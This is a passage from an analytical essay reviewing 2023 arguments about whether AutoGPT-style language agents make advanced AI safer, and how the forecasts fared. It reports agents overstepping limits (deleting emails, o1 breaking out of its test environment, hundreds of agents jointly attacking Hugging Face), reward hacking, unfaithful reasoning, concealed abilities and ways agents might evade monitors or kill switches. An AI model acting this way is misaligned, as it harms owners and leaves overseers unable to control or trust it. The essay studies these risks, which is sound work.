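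Events have supported him about the effort and the money. Constantin later admitted this in part, writing in *Rethinking AI* that she had "seriously underrated the AI industry". For example, she had expected industrial robots trained with AI to be too expensive to compete with conventional ones. She did not change her mind about agency. She still believed that humans and other mammals have a form of goal-seeking, possibly including awareness of their own existence, that current models lack. In her view, an AI would need that awareness before it could robustly protect itself or accumulate resources.

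The evidence since 2023 also favours Mowshowitz on causal models. A coding agent that fixes a bug has to predict what a change will do, make the change and compare the result with the prediction. This is causal reasoning, although software is an unusually orderly setting for it. He was less accurate about the source of improvement, since better models contributed far more than years of tinkering with wrappers. Agents also still have trouble keeping to a goal. One deleted emails after its summary left out an instruction not to.

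None of these results shows whether a goal survives a change of representation. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a week-long job concerning a company's customers, then switching the company halfway through to a new database that lists households instead of individual customers. An agent with robust goals would work out which households now mattered, while one without them might report that there were no customers left.

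Readers in *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, a LessWrong thread about her essay, criticised her concessions. One wrote that anybody who thinks AI is extremely hard to align, but a long way off, should still be very worried. Another expected future systems to have the abilities she described, and doubted that people could tell those systems from ones without the abilities. By these arguments, even if Constantin was right about AutoGPT, its weakness only delayed the danger.

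### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini: goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that wrapped agents greatly reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI. They counted AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Voyager as examples, but based their argument mainly on Generative Agents, an experiment researchers at Stanford and Google published that April.

The experiment placed 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character began with a short backstory that gave its occupation, relationships and goals. A wrapper recorded each character's observations as sentences in a file called the memory stream. The stream soon became too long to use whole, so GPT-3.5 scored each memory's importance, and the wrapper selected memories that were important and relevant to the moment. The model also drew general conclusions from the memories, for example about the character's values,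 and the wrapper saved these in the stream. Every day, the model wrote a plan based on the previous day and revised it as things happened.

One character in Smallville, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election. He asked for votes all day, and by the end the whole town was talking about his chances. The agents stayed coherent for longer than AutoGPT usually did, but Smallville required little of them. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had no economy and nothing that encouraged characters to pursue long-term goals or gather resources. The experiment shows that a wrapper can store goals and plans as readable text, but it provides little evidence about whether agents built this way can finish difficult work.

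Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that readable goals help with three problems in training AI by reward. One is that designers often reward the wrong thing. For example, researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. The owner of a language agent can write what they want, and the model does not interpret this as a request to flip the brick.

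Another problem is that a system can learn a goal that merely coincided with the right one during training. Researchers trained a system to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. A language model has already learned that spare keys are useless. The last problem is that nobody can easily read a system's goals from its parameters. A language agent's goals, beliefs and plans are sentences in a file, so people or a weaker AI could search the file for plans to gain power, and switch the agent off if they found any.

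An informal test by two of Mowshowitz's readers supports the point about common sense. They asked models whether an AI that ended cancer by eliminating all life on Earth had satisfied a man's request to end cancer. One reader asked GPT-3 four times and counted two of the answers as technically yes. The other asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 four times, and every answer objected that this was not what the man had wanted, although some allowed that the AI had technically achieved the goal. Eight answers are very weak evidence, but they suggest that stronger models are better at interpreting instructions, so an owner's wording need not be perfect.

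To estimate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started with figures from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had divided the path from AGI to catastrophe into steps and given each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. They lowered the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately, then worked out two interpretations of these reductions.

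| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than comparable unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems encounter inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four steps | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

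Their headline estimate is that language agents reduce the risk by about a factor of ten, but their two examples give factors of about 200 and about five. The difference comes entirely from how they turned "very substantially" and "moderately" into numbers.

The calculation is also more fragile than the separate steps suggest, because the reductions depend on the same assumptions. Let *s* be the chance that advanced AI consists of language agents and that their written goals are a reliable guide to what they will do. If the risk stays at 10 per cent whenever this is false, the overall risk cannot be lower than

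10% × (1 − *s*).

A tenfold reduction therefore requires *s* to be at least 0.9, and the figure of 0.05 per cent requires at least 0.995. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did consider deployment, and expected language agents to spread because they plan better than rival designs, are easier to use, and appeal to customers and governments who want systems they can understand. But 90 per cent is a high level of confidence, given that the best-known language agent could not complete a comparison of bicycle pumps.

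They also considered whether the model inside an agent might have goals of its own, such as a future GPT-10 that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own purposes. They replied that the model does not know its outputs control an agent. They added that, because its parameters do not change while the agent runs, it would have to save any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

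The first part of this reply was already wrong about AutoGPT, whose template told the model to make its decisions without help and gave it a list of commands. The second part assumes that someone reads the memory in time, but when agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody read their messages in time. And if training has given every call the same tendency, each call could act on it without a plan stored in the memory.

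Training has become the biggest difficulty for their argument. The agents they described took their goals from a file. The owner of a newer agent still writes the goal in English, but reinforcement learning on long tasks has shaped how the model pursues it. The model may have learned through reward hacking to satisfy a checking program instead of the owner, which would be the Lego problem again in a language agent.

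Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly foresaw this. They warned that companies would invest in agents trained by reinforcement learning if those outperformed language agents. They suggested keeping the readable design and confining reinforcement learning to separate modules for narrow tasks. Companies found it more effective to train the main model itself with reinforcement learning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer about written reasoning is also weaker for real agents than for their examples. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced reasoning to support an answer hinted at in the prompt, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent's prompt would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 had not made the mistake when they tried similar prompts. But when an agent browses the web, its prompt fills with text by strangers,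 including people who want to sell it a particular pump. Researchers still doubt that written reasoning reliably shows what a model is doing, and Drexler sees strong advantages in systems exchanging embeddings instead of words, which would leave people with less to read.

Some optimists suggested further safeguards, such as having GPT-4 rate how dangerous a stronger model's plans are, or running ten copies of the model and acting only if all ten recommend the same plan. Running ten copies would catch an occasional bad plan but would help much less against a tendency learned in training, because all ten would share it.

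### Comfort from failure, safety from success

These arguments cannot simply be added together to make a stronger case for optimism, since they imply different things about the same events.

| Reading | If wrapped agents keep failing | If wrapped agents succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Bounded services remain the better product | Services remain the safer design, but more people will build agents |
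| Constantin | Dangerous AI is probably still far off | It may be closer than she thought |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Developers turn to designs that are harder to read | Risk falls, provided that the written goals are the real ones |

Constantin is reassured if AutoGPT fails because models lack something fundamental. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need agents like AutoGPT to outperform the alternatives, because a safe design helps only if people use it. Each new success for these agents should therefore have worried Constantin and encouraged Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Someone who cited both for reassurance in 2023 was relying on AutoGPT being useless and also on its design becoming the standard way to build AI.

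Drexler and the philosophers disagree about models that are not agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accepted that avoiding agents altogether might be safer, but worried that a very capable question-answering model could develop goals unexpectedly. They therefore recommended investing in language agents over models without agency. Drexler believes that training for tasks normally produces intelligence without goals, so he sees no need to give a model a goal just to make that goal visible.

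He disagrees with Constantin about what intelligence requires. She considers agency central to it, so she expects AI without agency to remain limited. He expects AI to surpass people at planning, analysis and carrying out tasks without having goals of its own. Pessimists reject that combination for their own reasons, and *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* states their objection in its title.

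## How pessimists read the failures

Pessimists mostly agreed with optimists that AutoGPT did not work in 2023 and that GPT-4 seemed to have no lasting goals of its own. The pessimists worried about what people would do with such models next and what later models would be like.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The oldest of these arguments comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern first published in 2016, before language-model agents existed. It responded to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building advanced AI as a tool. A tool works out which action would best meet a goal and shows it to a person, whereas an agent also carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it proposes routes and the driver picks one.

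Gwern gave two reasons to expect that tools would lose to agents. One is economic. If a person's checking and choosing takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the job by a factor of at most

1 / *h*.

If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Drexler had conceded this for trading and missile guidance, but thought strategic decisions were slow enough for people to keep making them.

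Gwern also doubted that people's choices would keep improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and later picked among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is a problem for Drexler's design, in which people choose among good plans. But chess has a fixed definition of winning, whereas someone choosing between plans for a factory is partly deciding what they want.

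The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can look for the examples it would learn most from and try things that never appear in its data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern added that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose not to act.

AutoGPT seemed to confirm the pessimists' view because GPT-4 was close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, and someone turned it into an agent within about two weeks of its release. According to one participant in an online discussion of the argument, it had taken only a few weeks in mid-2020 for someone to connect OpenAI's models to a command line and try to make them autonomous.

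AutoGPT confirms that people will try to build agents, but not that agents are more useful than tools, and in 2023 they weren't. GPT-4 with hand-picked tools easily beat AutoGPT on the GAIA questions, and at Level 2 even GPT-4 without tools did better. The argument that an agent can always match a tool assumes, as Gwern stated, that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help, and nobody had trained GPT-4 to recognize this.

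Gwern predicted that people would prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse." AutoGPT was considerably worse, so its users' loss of interest fits his prediction. It also implies that buyers will switch to agents once the gap closes, and sales of coding agents since 2025 suggest that buyers have switched in programming. In a list of links, Gwern summarises Drexler's 2019 report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. On that reading, the two men disagree mainly about whether people will prefer agents.

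Gwern's argument about learning did badly in 2023 and better later. One critic replied that agents would have their uses, but that prediction on fixed data was the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 had gone into predicting text, and compared the result to a forklift with a light adapter on top. That was a good description of the model inside AutoGPT. Companies now rely on training models by having them attempt long tasks, which is closer to what Gwern described, although the models still learn to predict text first.

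Another reader had found the argument almost convincing until language models arrived. He thought they had surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, because they react to a prompt "then go silent again," and that no theorist had predicted this. Someone replied that they are full of agency, because they learned from text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, and they produce plans unprompted. The two meant different things by "agency." Language models can readily act as agents, as Drexler had also said. The first reader was looking for a drive to change the world without being asked, and his observation that language models lack it agrees with the model claim.

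*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a short reply posted online, quotes Drexler's attempt to preempt the objection in its title, where he writes that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated." The reply treats the objection as a poor reason to stop working on tools. Safe agents would probably contain tools as parts, and anyone who can build a safe agent can use the same methods to build an unsafe one, so every approach carries the danger.

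### The case for weak agents now

Mowshowitz accepted that people would turn models into agents, and asked when it would be best for them to start. In an April 2023 essay replying to Constantin, he wrote that AutoGPT had so far achieved "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He then conceded that some users found it good at market research, but said most of the favourable reports described jobs that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could do if prodded more. He also thought it telling that so few people were showing off results.

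Mowshowitz worried about what he called an agent overhang. If developers kept improving models but nobody built wrappers to turn them into agents, the models would become very capable while remaining harmless, until somebody wrote a wrapper and a powerful agent suddenly appeared. He would have preferred that nobody build agents at all, but ChaosGPT had shown him that this was unlikely. If agents were coming anyway, he wanted people to meet weak ones first, so that there would be warnings and chances to correct mistakes.

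METR's later measurements give a rough idea of the jump he feared. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's, three years later, was about twelve hours. If nobody had turned a model into an agent until 2026, the first agents might have had the longer horizon. The true jump would have been smaller, because developers had trained the later models to work as agents, which they would hardly have done in a world without agents. This also weakens his argument, because building weak agents early reduces the overhang but probably brings strong agents sooner, so it helps only if people use the warnings.

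*LLMs as a planning overhang* extends this idea, treating language models as harmless in themselves but likely to speed up the progress of real agents once they exist, since an agent could use them to plan. It therefore considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planning tools. This is almost the opposite of Drexler's advice, which was to build excellent planners and leave agents optional.

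Some people started learning from AutoGPT at once. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay submitted code to give AutoGPT a kill switch. Another pointed out that it would be harder to make an agent that would not notice and remove the switch, and whose helper agents would shut down with it. The public was less careful. A visitor to the project's voice chat, where people streamed their first runs day and night, reported that they most often tried the task "make paperclips", the AI's goal in the standard story of AI catastrophe.

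Mowshowitz also proposed an experiment that would have avoided ChaosGPT's main flaw, which was that its user had given it the goal of dominance. Researchers would put an agent into an online game and tell it to collect as much gold as possible. They would make sure it could play well and had some way to gain control, such as buying more accounts with the gold it earned. If it then shut out the other players, it would have done so without being told to. He warned that the game would not contain the agent completely, because a capable enough one might achieve its goal by persuading the human players.

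### How his forecasts did

Mowshowitz made a long list of predictions with vague dates and expected to change his mind about many of them within weeks. Most of the predictions can now be judged.

| Forecast, April 2023 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For now, programs like AutoGPT will achieve little and cause no string of major incidents | AutoGPT answered one of GAIA's 245 Level 2 questions, and ChaosGPT posted tweets | Right |
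| The most successful agents will at first be narrower and more closely supervised | AutoGPT's company moved to fixed workflows | Right |
| Economic effects will begin with models of about GPT-4.5's level, or in about a year | Coding agents took off in 2025, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.5 | Right about the models, about a year early on the date |
| Agents built on GPT-5 will be much more robust, and scarier | The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 3.6 hours with GPT-5 | Right |
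| Instructions hidden in web pages and emails will be a major problem | Agents in a 2026 study obeyed people who were not their owners | Broadly right |
| By the end of 2023, people will have released agents that nobody can shut down | ARC Evals found that December that GPT-4 agents were far from surviving on their own | Probably wrong |
| A popular game full of AI characters will appear within the year | No such game became a hit | Wrong |

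His predictions were most accurate about how well agents would work and least accurate about how quickly people would build striking things with them. He also overestimated how easy the agents would be to fix. He thought it would be "easy enough" to keep AutoGPT from getting caught in loops, but eight months later loops still ended more than half of one agent's failed runs in the ARC Evals study.

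The second forecast in the table matters most for the services reading because much of it fits Drexler's view. Mowshowitz expected the best early agents to be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded", both in what they tried to do and in how they did it. Such agents would draw on a known set of tricks, people would check their work, and many would ask for help when they needed it.

The two men had different reasons, though. Drexler thinks bounded systems are the better product, so they should remain popular as models improve. Mowshowitz saw them as a way to cope with unreliable models. He expected that once agents worked, economic pressure would lead people to deploy more of them, give them more authority and take them "off the leash". The retreat from AutoGPT to fixed workflows fits both views. Later events fit Mowshowitz's somewhat better, because people have given agents longer unattended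 jobs as the agents have become more reliable, although most customers still assign one job at a time.

### Goals and thoughts in English

Seth Herd, who had spent some twenty years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, was more frightened and more hopeful than Mowshowitz. His *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* predicted that within about a year the internet would be full of bots built on language models. The first wrappers had taken days to write, so he thought improvements would come easily. Anyone would be able to run such a bot, and he considered defence harder than attack. He concluded that the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, to the point of breaking all encryption.

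These agents take their goals and do their thinking in English, which could make them easier to steer and read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini later built their case for safety on the same feature. Herd paid more attention to the problems it left unsolved. People can still choose a bad goal, and he was appalled by a suggestion to give every agent the aim of reducing suffering, presumably because killing everyone would achieve it. An agent can misread its goal or lose track of it while pursuing subgoals. Its behaviour can drift if it keeps learning, and training can give its underlying model aims that nobody wrote down.

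Herd also made a hopeful argument in the comments on Mowshowitz's essay. He said a person could tell a bot to make a lot of money selling shoes and also to make the world a better place, and it would try to do both. He had informally asked GPT-4 about conflicts between profit and ethics, and found its answers like those of an intelligent and fairly ethical person. Another reader objected that OpenAI had spent a great deal of money and effort to make the model behave that way, and that anyone with a leaked model could train the ethics out again. Herd agreed that bots benefit from that training, but said an owner can add further instructions, such as to check before doing anything that might harm people.

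Such instructions work only while they remain in the agent's context. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, lost its instruction to ask before acting. In 2023, Herd had listed this kind of failure among the problems that stating goals in English would not solve.

Progress was slower than he expected. In a comment from around the end of 2024, he gave two main reasons. He had assumed that models would reason well step by step if a wrapper prompted them to, but people rarely write down every step of their thinking, so the models had seen too few examples. Developers had to train models specially to do this, beginning with OpenAI's o1. He had also assumed that a model could easily read the code behind a web page, but that code was messy, and developers spent their time working around misread pages until models could view pages as images. He added that companies had been more interested in building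 better models than better agents.

Some of these reasons fit more than one of the three explanations of AutoGPT's failures. The trouble with web pages came partly from the wrapper, which gave the model the page's code instead of a picture, and partly from the model's lack of vision. The reasoning problem fits partly under both the capability and missing-agency explanations. Herd's original essay expected the loop to supply reflective thought, but the loop did not supply enough of it. Special training did, which supports the view that the models lacked a skill, but one that language models could acquire.

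That training also gives reason to doubt his hopeful prediction. In 2023 an agent's English reasoning imitated how people explain themselves. Developers now reward models for reasoning that leads to success, whether or not a reader can follow it.

### One model or many services

In mid-2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, published an update to Drexler's 2019 report. He still agreed with much of it, but thought it had missed general models that developers train once and then adapt to many jobs. He had understood the report to describe a world in which developers train a separate model from scratch for every task and automation spreads gradually from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive, though he allowed that this might not be Drexler's own view.

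Barnett used invented figures to show why general models change this. In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but automating a hundred tasks costs $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with a general one. Automation would therefore arrive all at once, because almost every other task becomes cheap to automate after the first. He guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything would take between a hundred thousand and ten billion times as much training computation.

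Barnett also concluded that only a few companies could afford to train the leading models. Most AI systems would descend from a few common ancestors, so a flaw in one could spread through the whole economy, but it would also be easier to control a few developers than many. Specialised systems would survive because small models are cheaper to run and a translator, for example, does not need the breadth of a chief executive. Barnett saw all this as an update to Drexler's model, not a refutation. A commenter objected that Drexler had not been predicting how concentrated AI development would be, and recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole system of services housed on one floor of a DeepMind building. Barnett replied that Drexler's report allowed for concentrated development, but that general models made it nearly certain.

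Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, objected to Barnett crediting Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity. He thought the field was moving the other way, because all copies of ChatGPT had the same parameters, the same memories and largely the same values. OpenAI upgraded them together, and they had no factions or power struggles. Three big laboratories had built three big models instead of the economy of modular parts that Drexler had pictured.

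Barnett replied that Kokotajlo had shown GPT-4 to be more general than Drexler expected, but not more unified. GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with other copies to achieve long-term goals, and was "just a bounded service", as Drexler had described. If some future GPT took over the world, Barnett expected millions of copies to do it as a coalition. The copies might coordinate so well that they amounted to one agent, but he did not think this was obvious. He granted that they shared memories, but said their values depended partly on the prompt, and he thought it speculative to say that they had no factions when nobody had yet watched groups of them work together. He added that general models could still end up doing specialised jobs, just as human labour is divided even though human assistants can do almost anything.

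Kokotajlo and Barnett also argued about a scenario that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted in 2017, which Kokotajlo considered more prophetic than Drexler's report. In it, one laboratory trains an AI whose preferences nobody can read. Staff patch the misbehaviour they notice until the AI learns what they want to hear and begins to conceal some of its abilities. Barnett agreed with Yudkowsky about opacity, since Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent services would be, but said that this was already fairly obvious in 2017. He thought AI would speed up its own development by helping researchers, who would gradually become unnecessary, rather than by one network rewriting itself. He found it unrealistic that a model would create subordinate agents during training. He called the idea of a small agent plotting inside the model "totally speculative" and saw no significant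 evidence for it from real training runs. He also expected training to select strongly for impressive performance, which would make models unlikely to hide what they could do.

Kokotajlo answered that everyone agreed AI would first help human researchers, and that companies such as Microsoft were openly trying to build agents. He admitted that Barnett might be right about hidden abilities. He expected danger to arise as developers scaled up language models, put them in setups like AutoGPT's, and added continual learning, meaning that the model keeps changing as it works. The goals of such systems would increasingly sit in the parameters rather than the prompt, partly because training goes wrong and partly because companies want models with dependable values. He proposed betting on the outcome and revisiting it in two years, and Barnett was open to the idea.

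Three years later, Kokotajlo has been right about the setup. Coding agents are larger models in a loop even simpler than AutoGPT's, and Barnett's "bounded service" fits the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits these agents. Kokotajlo was also mostly right that one general model would fill the various roles, since products like Claude Code use general models for searching, planning and writing code. These agents' parameters stay fixed while they work, so continual learning has not arrived in the form he described.

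Training on long tasks has moved goals partway into the parameters, by giving models lasting habits in how they pursue the goals in their prompts. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite a case in which o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This shows that o1 persisted on an assigned task, but not that it wanted anything once the task was over, which is what the model claim denies.

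The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives each man some support on whether copies would act together. Barnett had pointed out that nobody had seen groups of copies coordinating, and then about 1,200 agents did so without permission. But about 500 of them did not join the attack, which is hard to reconcile with a single unified entity, although we can't tell from the count alone whether they declined. The incident also looked more like Barnett's coalition. The agents made their plans in messages that investigators could read afterwards, so it provides no evidence of a hidden plotter inside the model.

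### Harmless models as no evidence

By the end of 2023, some people were citing the good behaviour of language models as evidence that advanced AI would be safe. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, responded that December in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He agreed that language models were basically safe and had no inner planner pursuing its own aims. He thought developers could scale them up a thousandfold, with the same kind of training, and they still wouldn't develop agency or end the world. This is a stronger version of the model claim than Drexler's.

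Ruthenis argued that the fear of advanced AI comes from looking at people, who can plan in private, deceive each other and fight bitterly over small differences in values, and that a more intelligent system of the same kind would be dangerous. He held that general intelligence requires such planning, so a system without it is not generally intelligent. Optimists see that language models lack this planning and conclude that the fear was mistaken, but Ruthenis thought the evidence showed that language models are the wrong kind of system to learn from. He compared this to studying gorillas' brains to win a philosophical debate with a person.

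On his account, then, whatever limits the models' danger also limits what they can do. AutoGPT fits this view, since it was both harmless and useless, apparently for the same reason. He expected researchers to keep looking for a way past the limit, because the big laboratories wanted general intelligence. He thought someone would find a change that removed it, still think of the system as a slightly modified language model, and go on believing that language models are safe.

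The argument depends on the claim that general intelligence requires hidden planning, which commenters disputed. One pointed out that a model might be unable to plan within a forward pass, the single run of computation that produces one token, while an agent built from it planned very well in written text. Much of the danger from secret scheming would then disappear, as long as the text showed the real reasoning. This commenter gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate research before it could plan within a pass. Another thought the chance much higher, and imagined a person who does all their thinking in an inner monologue. If forbidden to think about scheming, that person would be a terrible schemer but could still be an excellent researcher. A third replied that nobody was on course to make written reasoning reliable enough for this. Ruthenis answered that a system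 that could automate all research must be able to plan toward goals. The first commenter agreed, but said the planning could happen in the text.

This restates the design claim, because it puts the agency in the wrapper and its notes. Ruthenis allowed that a wrapped model might no longer count as a mere language model. He suspected that wrapping would take too much computation and that a new architecture would produce general intelligence first. He based this partly on AutoGPT's consistent failure, and said he would not be astonished if some clever method worked. Herd replied that ordinary improvements to memory and control might be enough, at perhaps ten times as many model calls as plain prompting. Both estimates look wrong now. Long jobs take far more calls than Herd estimated, but companies can afford them, and the agents that do these jobs still run on language models.

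Ruthenis's claim that language models are safe at any scale has become hard to test, because he made it conditional on the training methods of 2023 and developers have since changed them. In his terms, training on long tasks could be either the small, unnoticed tweak that takes models out of the safe class or an ordinary improvement that leaves them in it. He gave no way to tell from outside which class a system belongs to, so he could answer every report of good behaviour by saying that the model is not yet the dangerous kind. The same reasoning would make bad behaviour uninformative too, so ChaosGPT's threats would be no more evidence about general AI than GPT-4's politeness.

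Commenters also called his title overstated, arguing that careful experiments on current models could provide relevant evidence. He conceded that the title might not be the most accurate, but mostly stood by it.

Ruthenis and Mowshowitz disagreed about the value of weak agents. Mowshowitz wanted people to gain experience with them, which helps only if the lessons carry over to strong agents. Ruthenis argued that AI that makes people more productive speeds up progress toward dangerous AI as well as safety work, and he saw no reason to expect safety to gain more. A reader replied that trying to solve only the final problem, without dealing with the earlier stages, was unlikely to work. The reader compared this to a team that won't accept customers until its chat app supports every language, and said such a team would probably never release anything and would meet unexpected problems.

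So far, some lessons from AutoGPT have applied to later agents and others have not. Agents still lose track of whatever drops out of their prompt, as AutoGPT did, so people who had watched it repeat its searches could have predicted that a later agent would forget an instruction about emails. But nothing AutoGPT did would have led them to expect hundreds of agents to set up a message board and attack another company.
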